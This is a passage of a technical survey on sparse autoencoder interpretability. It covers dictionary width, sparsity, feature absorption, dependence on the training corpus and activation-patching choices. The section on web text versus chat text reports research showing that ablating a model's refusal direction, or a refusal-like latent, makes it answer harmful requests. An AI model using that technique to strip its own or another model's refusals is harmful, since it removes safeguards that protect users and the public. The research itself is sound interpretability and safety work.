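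Of the 1,536 latents in the larger of the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding these latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information about the phrase.

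Seed noise can't account for much of the 43%, since SAEs of the same width shared 94% of their latents at the same threshold.

The remaining latents of the larger SAE overlapped with latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues removed the matching latents from the smaller SAE and inserted their counterparts as a group. On average, these swaps reduced both L0 and the error. By adding the novel latents and then making the swaps, they could move step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. New latents appeared at each stage, so none of the smaller SAEs was complete.

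### SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which simple splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with coloured shapes. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A wider SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity objective favours the nine latents even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

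To take such combinations apart, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It learns to rebuild each latent's direction from a few more basic directions, called meta-latents. For the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

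GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. It then used the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick that latent out of five, and was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

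This is good evidence that many latents in wide SAEs are partly combinations of broader ones, but weaker evidence that they are entirely combinations, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. The meta-SAE also has its own width and L0, so the pieces it finds are no more canonical than the latents it decomposes.

### Feature absorption

Feature splitting produces more latents than a researcher expects, but each still activates as its description suggests. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. A general latent seems to track a concept but fails to activate on some clear examples because a more specific latent activates on them instead.

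The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let l be the direction for "starts with L" and n the direction for "lion", and suppose that both have length one and are at right angles. The token "lamp" then has the activation l, and "lion" has l + n, because every "lion" also starts with L. (Real tokens contain many other features, which this example leaves out.) With one latent for each direction, both activate on "lion" with strength 1, and the L1 penalty is 2. Now replace the "lion" latent with a merged one that has this decoder vector:

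d = (l + n)/√2

This vector also has length one. An activation of √2, or about 1.41, reconstructs "lion" exactly, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 and the reconstruction error stays at zero. But the "starts with L" latent must then have an activation of 0 on "lion", or the output would contain l twice. An encoder vector of l − n achieves this, giving the latent an activation of 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion".

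Chanin and colleagues prove the general case for a decoder whose vectors can have any length, where the merged latent costs only 1. They describe the degree of absorption with a number δ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If p₁₁ is the fraction of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the fraction with only the general one, the expected penalty is:

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so training favours complete absorption. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty but a similar incentive, because merging frees one of its k places for another latent. Absorption also requires a specific latent, so a narrow SAE without a "lion" latent would have to use the general one.

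To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used prompts that ask for a word's first letter, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by further words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations and compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder vector was most similar to it. The probes did better than the latents of every Gemma Scope SAE.

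One SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a "starts with S" latent with an F1 of 0.81. This latent did not activate on the word "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Another latent, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, activated instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

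Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S information that the SAE had moved into that latent.

Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, it activated none of the letter's latents, and one latent aligned with the probe had a much larger ablation effect than any other. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. This rate rose with width and with sparsity, and absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

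The thresholds come from manual inspection, and the absorption rate is probably too low because it ignores cases where several latents absorb a feature together or where the general latent is still weakly active. In the artificial data, for example, the general latent's activation fell from 1 to 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

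### Nested SAEs

Chanin and colleagues thought that tuning width or sparsity would not solve absorption. A 2025 design changed the training objective instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, like Russian nesting dolls. The loss adds up the errors of all these nested SAEs:

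L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The loss also includes a small term that revives dead latents. The "lion" example shows why penalizing the error of each nested reconstruction discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest nested SAE has a "starts with L" latent but none for "lion". If the "starts with L" latent is inactive on "lion", the smallest SAE reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active, only n is missing and the error is 1. An ordinary SAE has no nested error terms, so it is not penalized when the general latent is inactive on "lion".

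Bussmann and colleagues first showed the effect on artificial data with known features. An ordinary SAE's general latents did not activate when a more specific one was active, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features. The researchers then studied a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general one that also responded to "Lily".

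Finally, they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The comparison below uses BatchTopK, which applies the limit k on average over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Both SAEs have an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
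| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training a Matryoshka SAE with five nested SAEs took about 50% longer, but most of the quality measures held steady or improved as the Matryoshka SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Other designs often got worse as they grew.

With the nested design, the researcher still has to choose L0 and now also the nested sizes, which influence how general the first latents are. Some absorption also remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that nested training does not fully solve the problems of SAEs and that further methods should reduce the remaining redundancy.

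### An L0 that is too low

Researchers who introduce a new kind of SAE usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. This treats L0 as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it.

They tested this on artificial data, where the true features are known. In the smallest test, five features at right angles to each other were each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first one. When the first feature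 tended to be absent while the others were present, the four latents picked up a negative component of it. Similarly, a latent for French poetry in an SAE trained on a language model might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

Training favours the mixture because it lowers the average reconstruction error. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both have strength 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the latent tilts towards B, with weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B before rescaling to length one, the errors are about 0.31 in the first group and 0.08 in the second, and the average is 0.154. In this example B never occurs without A, so an SAE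 that could also change its other latent would lower the error further by learning A and the merged direction (A + B)/√2, which is the absorption pattern again.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for TopK SAEs when the features are orthogonal. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

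In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. The true features, used as a dictionary at the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who judged dictionaries by plotting error against L0 would therefore reject the correct one. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct, whereas mixing affected every latent at an L0 of 5.

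The damage from a low L0 was also hard to undo. SAEs that began training with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 recovered the true features, but those that began at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

The best L0 depends on the SAE's width. An SAE with 25 latents, trained on the same 50 features, worked best at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. Even at that L0, its latents contained traces of the features it had no room for. This may matter for Matryoshka SAEs, since their inner SAEs are narrow.

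### Finding an L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features are active on a token of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors. With h latents and decoder vectors dᵢ, it is:

c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

If latents mix in the same unwanted features, their directions become more alike. For example, if two otherwise unrelated latents each have a component of 0.3 along a third direction, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. On the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

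The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using three seeds at each of a range of L0 values. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200. Probes that used a few latents also did best at about this L0 on a set of over 100 classification tasks. The researchers estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

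The agreement between c_dec and the probes supports the claim that a very low L0 damages latents in language models too. The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the metric could be used to rule out low values but not to find the best one. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents appeared to be active too often and others too rarely, which suggests that no single value suits every latent. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec together with other tests. Using c_dec also requires training SAEs at many L0 values, and their procedure for adjusting L0 automatically during training needed a lot of tuning on real models.

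In the 2024 absorption study, which has the same first author as the 2025 study, the clearest first-letter latents in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma 2 2B came from SAEs with a lower L0, about 25 to 50. The two results are not strictly comparable. The 2024 test scored single latents from Gemma Scope on one kind of task, while the layer 12 probes in 2025 could combine 16 latents, which would help when a concept is split. Chanin and colleagues also warned against reading an optimal L0 from their 2024 plots, since the best value varied from letter to letter. But a researcher who followed those plots would choose an L0 several times lower than one who followed the 2025 probes.

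### When a study reports a missing feature

A study that finds no latent for a concept in an SAE, and concludes that the model has no feature for it, could reach the opposite conclusion with a wider or narrower SAE. For example, a search for a "make sure" latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 small would fail in an SAE with 768 latents but succeed in one with 1,536. A search for a single "starts with L" latent could succeed in a narrow SAE but fail in a wide one that has split it into separate uppercase and lowercase latents.

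Absorption produces a more specific error. A researcher who used the "starts with S" latent to check which words the model recognizes as beginning with S would conclude that it doesn't recognize "short", though the ablation experiment shows that it does. The same error would be more serious with a latent for deception that didn't activate on one kind of lie, since its description wouldn't mention the exception. The kind of error also depends on L0. At low L0, the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope had high precision and low recall, so they missed many true cases. At high L0, they had high recall and low precision, so a study could report a concept where it was absent.

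An SAE can also learn latents for features the model doesn't have. For example, it may learn a "blue square" latent only because merging "blue" and "square" lowers L0, even though the model represents the two separately.

Failing to find a concept with one SAE is therefore evidence about the model only if the result holds across several widths and L0 values and a linear probe also fails to find the concept. The probe is the more direct check, and it detected the first letter of "short" when the general latent did not.

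Conclusions that average over many latents seem to depend less on these settings. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) separates the influence of script, wording, language and meaning on SAE latents. Its results for Gemma 3 27B were nearly the same with about 16,000 latents as with 262,000, and the pattern also held when L0 went from small to large. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE latents to generate varied training data, found that its method was not very sensitive to width between 16,384 and 131,072 or to k between 10 and 40. Neither result shows that any particular latent would stay the same, since an average can hold steady while individual latents split or merge.

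### Choosing a width for a purpose

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is correct and that researchers should try several and keep the one that suits their task. A few thousand latents may be easier to read for a broad overview of a model's concepts, but finding a rare concept requires more. They do not explain how to tell which width suits a task before testing it, and Bussmann and colleagues note that training and evaluating a range of SAEs takes a lot of compute.

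*Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical image segmentation, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the model's activations. It chose 16 because the smaller dictionary gave unspecific latents and the larger one had more feature splitting and many more dead latents. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies dictionaries to the weights that turn a model's final activations into token scores. On Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the width at the larger sparsity budget improved the fit but left more rarely active latents.

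*ELROND* (2026), a study of an image-generating diffusion model, kept k at 32 and increased the SAE's width from 2,048 to 65,536. The number of active latents rose from 1,497 to 9,228, but their share of the dictionary fell from 73% to 14%, so the study chose the narrowest dictionary as the most efficient. This criterion measures how much of its dictionary the SAE uses, not what the latents represent. The count also doesn't show whether the roughly 7,700 additional active latents were new directions or finer versions of old ones. Stitching would help to distinguish the two.

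Even comparing L0 across widths requires choosing between an absolute count and a percentage of the width. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) treats raw L0 as not comparable between dictionaries of different widths and also reports L0 as a percentage of the width. An L0 of 64 is 0.39% of 16,384 latents but 0.10% of 65,536. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead compare L0 with an absolute count, the number of features active in the data. Which of two SAEs is sparser can depend on the convention used.

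Two reasonable scores can also be highest at different settings for the same data. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) trained SAEs on a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. Faithfulness to the model's prediction scored highest with 640 latents, and the plausibility of the explanations scored highest with 1,280. With 1,280 latents and sparsity budgets from 32 to 512, faithfulness was highest at a budget of 64 and plausibility at 512. Plausibility rose and fell irregularly, from 0.716 at a budget of 64 to 0.756 at 128, 0.714 at 256 and 0.763 at 512. Some of this variation may come from the training seed, and repeated runs at each setting would show how much.

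## The text on which features are learned and read

Width and L0 determine how finely an SAE divides a model's activations, but those activations come from text that a researcher chose. An SAE learns its latents from a training corpus, and researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most. Using different text at either step can lead to a different feature, even though the model stays the same.

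### One neuron with three meanings

The problem with reading top examples is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a special token representing the whole sentence. They treated each of these numbers as a neuron and looked for the sentences on which it was highest.

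Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had only one of these corpora could have described the neuron confidently, but the description would have been different for each corpus.

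To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the activation space, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether the sentences were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
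| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. We have no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything, so a clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the direction has a meaning. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

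One cause is that each corpus covers only part of the activation space, and a linear classifier could tell the four sources apart with high accuracy. Another is that similar sentences lie close together. Suppose the space has two dimensions and the neuron is the first coordinate. In a corpus of questions, song questions lie near (2, 5) and maths questions near (1, 3). In an encyclopedia, dated events lie near (2, −4) and population figures near (1, −2). The neuron is highest on song questions in the question corpus and on dated events in the encyclopedia. Each list of top sentences looks consistent because it comes from a single cluster, but the neuron has the same value for both clusters, so its value doesn't show which cluster a sentence is in.

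Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two sets of distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.026 for neurons with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear (p = 0.0004), but both values are so low that clustering may not be the main cause, as the paper claims. Annotators contributed too, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

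Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the counts rose or fell steadily through all five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance (2 of the 120 possible orders). This happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once, but less than a tenth of the rate in any one corpus.

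### Top examples for SAE latents

SAEs are meant to separate the features that a single neuron mixes, so a latent should be less prone to the illusion. But recent studies still find that a latent's top examples can mislead.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates text that activates a latent instead of searching a corpus for it. It tests 512 of the roughly 131,000 latents in an SAE. For 31% of the 512, the best of eight generated texts activated the latent more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. However, the generated texts failed to activate 11% of the latents and were less varied than samples from a corpus.

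The description a latent receives can also depend on whether the examples come from one context or several. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active over long stretches of text. When a language model described one of them from five examples in the same context, the descriptions were specific, such as observing information about competitors or other users. With five examples from different contexts, they became vague, such as references to named entities within a larger domain. Steering the model with these latents seemed to bring up the specific concepts, which fits the paper's hypothesis that the latents attach to whatever the current context is about. If that is right, these latents have no fixed topic, and a researcher who reads examples from only one document will wrongly find one.

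*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) argues more generally that such descriptions state what the examples have in common rather than what the latent represents. It trains a system to write a description directly from the decoder vector. This removes the corpus from the reading step, but the system learns from existing pairs of latents and explanations, so it could inherit errors from explanations written from top examples.

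### Web text, chat text and refusal

The training corpus can determine whether an SAE has a latent for a concept at all. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had identified earlier. It is the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions:

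r = mean(x on harmful instructions) − mean(x on harmless instructions)

Removing this direction from the activations makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The direction is a useful target because researchers know it affects behaviour and can compute it without an SAE.

Kissane and colleagues trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One learned from the Pile, a large corpus of web pages and other text, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of user instructions and chatbot answers. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings, and both corpora had the model's chat formatting. On the standard measures, each SAE does moderately better on the corpus it was trained on. The last column shows how much the model's next-token loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations.

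| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys | LmSys | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | LmSys | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| LmSys | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

The difference was much larger for refusal. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless instructions. They took the top k decoder vectors and fitted the weighted sum that came closest to the refusal direction:

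r ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_k d_k

The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to get a better fit than the LmSys SAE got with one. The top LmSys latent was active on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The top Pile latent was often active at the end of an assistant's answer, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

The Pile SAE did have a latent related to harm, but it was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than specifically at the end of a harmful request. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the direction of the most refusal-like LmSys latent from the model bypassed refusals more effectively than removing that of its Pile counterpart, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction. A study using the Pile SAE could thus conclude that the model spreads refusal over dozens of features,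 while results from the LmSys SAE suggest a single feature. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a latent for them.

The SAE's training text mattered more than the model that supplied the activations. An SAE trained on the base model with LmSys text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with Pile text. So did an SAE trained only on the LmSys instructions, about 100 million tokens.

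These additional SAEs make it less likely that the result came from chance variation between random seeds. However, Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per combination of model and corpus. They also tested only one small model family and one SAE architecture, and they didn't vary the sparsity penalty. A wider SAE might learn a refusal latent from the Pile.

### Retraining on chat data at Google DeepMind

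Google DeepMind trained its Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any answers from the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, suspected that these SAEs had missed features specific to chat. They trained new SAEs on data that included the model's chat answers and also fine-tuned the existing SAEs on such answers. The two approaches gave similar results.

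The test was to detect harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. The best single latent did significantly better after the SAEs were fine-tuned on chat data, which agrees with the result on Qwen. It still did worse than a linear probe on the raw activations, which had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. On the same prompts, probes trained on SAE reconstructions scored 0.048 below the raw-activation probe with the original SAEs and 0.039 below it with the fine-tuned ones.

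Chat data therefore closed part of the gap, and the cause of the rest is unclear. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case no single latent would match a probe that combines many features. The SAEs may also have failed to learn a feature that exists. In a reply to the post, the researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers than a linear probe. If he is right, we can infer little from the remaining gap about the training text or about SAEs in particular.

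The evaluation text also complicates the comparison. The team found its automatic interpretability scores hard to interpret because they depended strongly on the dataset.

### Text that the model wrote itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that outside text can be unlike anything a model has seen, or too complex for it. An SAE trained on such text may learn latents that reflect the corpus instead of the model. They instead had each model generate the corpus, starting from only the token that marks the start of a text, and collected about 100 million tokens for most models.

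Agreement between seeds is the share of decoder vectors with a one-to-one match at the usual threshold of 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, agreement was 29.1% with the model's own text and between 12.8% and 22.3% with three instruction datasets. Pythia had no instruction training, so these datasets were unusual text for it. On Pythia 1.4B, agreement was 71.45% with the model's own text, 71.38% with one instruction dataset, and 61.1% with another. The first two differ by about 10 of the SAE's 14,336 latents, which is too few to count as a difference with only one pair of seeds per corpus.

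Text from a different model in the same family also lowered the agreement. An SAE for Pythia 2.8B reached only 22.9% with text that Pythia 1.4B generated. Both models had the same training data, so this supports the idea that the match between text and model matters.

The advantage disappeared against web text, where the model's own text gave the lowest agreement for four of the five models.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
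|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on generated data improves stability across seeds, but it does so only compared with training on the instruction datasets. Cho and colleagues think that web text is varied enough to cover what these models know, and that their generated text may lack variety. In the text from Gemma 2B, for example, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token. All the agreement figures come from short training runs, and longer ones might change the comparison.

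SAEs trained on the generated text did better on other measures. They scored highest in 12 of 18 tests that classified text from SAE outputs. In five of seven models, they also had fewer "fake features", meaning latents that were active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Cho and colleagues did not check whether individual latents were interpretable.

Training the SAE on text generated by the model would probably not have solved the refusal problem either. A model generating text without a prompt is unlikely to write many harmful requests, so the training data would contain few of the activations that precede a refusal.

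### Domain-specific and misdescribed latents

If a latent doesn't behave as described on new text, it may be domain-specific, tracking the described concept in only one kind of text. The description is then correct but needs a qualifier. Or the latent may be misdescribed and track something else, in which case the description was already wrong for the original corpus.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE latents as classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

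They first considered whether their eight-latent classifier relied on irrelevant latents. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on French by just 0.024, so the latent itself was the problem. They then translated "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The latent's description was right for English, which makes the latent domain-specific.

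Another latent separated examples connected with Italy from the rest with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", can't explain why the latent picks out Italian concepts. Perhaps the passages used to generate the description mentioned Italy mainly through authors' surnames, though Kantamneni and colleagues don't trace the cause.

Testing a description on held-out text from several sources can show whether a latent is domain-specific or its description is wrong, provided that each source includes examples with and without the concept. Suppose a latent's top examples in Quora questions suggest "song titles". A researcher collects 100 sentences with song titles and 100 without from each of three sources: Quora, Wikipedia and novels. If the latent is active on 90 of the Quora sentences with song titles, 5 of those without, and almost nothing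 from the other sources, it is a domain-specific latent for song titles. If it is also active on 80 Quora sentences that quote a film or a book, the description was wrong, and "quoted titles" or "quotation marks" would fit better. The top ten examples alone can't show this, because they include no sentences on which the latent is inactive.

The sentences without the concept should resemble those with it in form and topic. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which tested SAEs on images, warns that a low rate of false alarms on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee reliable detection, because a latent may stay inactive on nearly all of them, including new examples of its own concept. The paper also found that latents can detect an unseen concept accurately while covering only part of its meaning.

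A quicker check is to write new text from the description and see whether it activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, describes as web development instructions. Texts written from this description did not activate the latent at all, but texts about the programming language Dart and its libraries activated it strongly. The description was too broad, and a list of top examples would not have revealed this if the corpus contained little other web programming. This is one hand-picked case in a paper that proposes a competing method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

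Abstract concepts are harder to test. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) looked for latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They searched with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and the best latents reached about 80% accuracy. Some of these latents also worked on equations with missing variables, but they did poorly on yes-or-no questions from another dataset. Searching with the yes-or-no questions instead gave considerably worse results overall.

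A latent that fails in this way could be a domain-specific part of an answerability feature. It could also track something narrower, such as whether the passage mentions the subject of the question, in which case "answerability" is the wrong name. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these possibilities, but testing the latent on unanswerable questions whose passages mention the subject would.

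When one latent fails, the SAE may still have others for the same concept. On layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and a set of questions about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. A researcher who tested only the latents selected on SQuAD would have concluded that this layer had no usable latent for these questions.

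## The corruption and the metric in activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses what a latent represents, which the passages that activate the latent don't show. But the researcher's choice of corrupted prompt and metric can change which components look important.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) systematically compared different corruptions, metrics and numbers of layers patched at once, on tasks that other researchers had already studied.

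### The normalized effect of a patch

In the earlier IOI example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, where "Mary" replaces the second "John". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with its value from the clean run.

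The normalized effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes, where LD is the logit difference:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the patched run gives −2.1, the effect is 1.4/7, or 0.2. If it gives −4.2, the effect is −0.1, so the head's clean output pushes the model further towards the wrong name. Zhang and Nanda averaged these effects over 500 prompts for each of the 144 heads. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean of all heads.

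### Noise or a swapped name

Swapping a key token for a similar one, as in this example, is called symmetric token replacement. The main alternative, Gaussian noise, adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study how models recall facts. The standard deviation of the noise is usually three times that of the embeddings.

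Zhang and Nanda applied both corruptions to the second "John" and scored the patches by the probability of the right name, the logit difference, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean run's. The table shows how many heads Zhang and Nanda detected in each class of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads signal that a name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from that name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. Negative name movers push against the right answer.

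| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
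| Noise | KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All the detected heads belong to the known circuit, but each combination found only five to eight of these 13. With probability as the metric, the swap and the noise detected sets of heads whose Jaccard index was only 0.44. Under probability and KL divergence, noise also wrongly marked head 10 in layer 0 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name.

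Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in training. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. A swap preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged. After noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the other. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (an effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49).

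Noise did worse on a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With the logit difference as the metric, the swap detected five heads and noise detected eight, with only three in common. Four of the five heads from the swap also appear in earlier circuits for this task. But on a Python task, the same two heads stood out under both corruptions and all three metrics. These were the two heads that earlier work had identified as moving the answer to the output. Changing the method can therefore change which weaker components are detected without changing the strongest ones.

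### Which token to change

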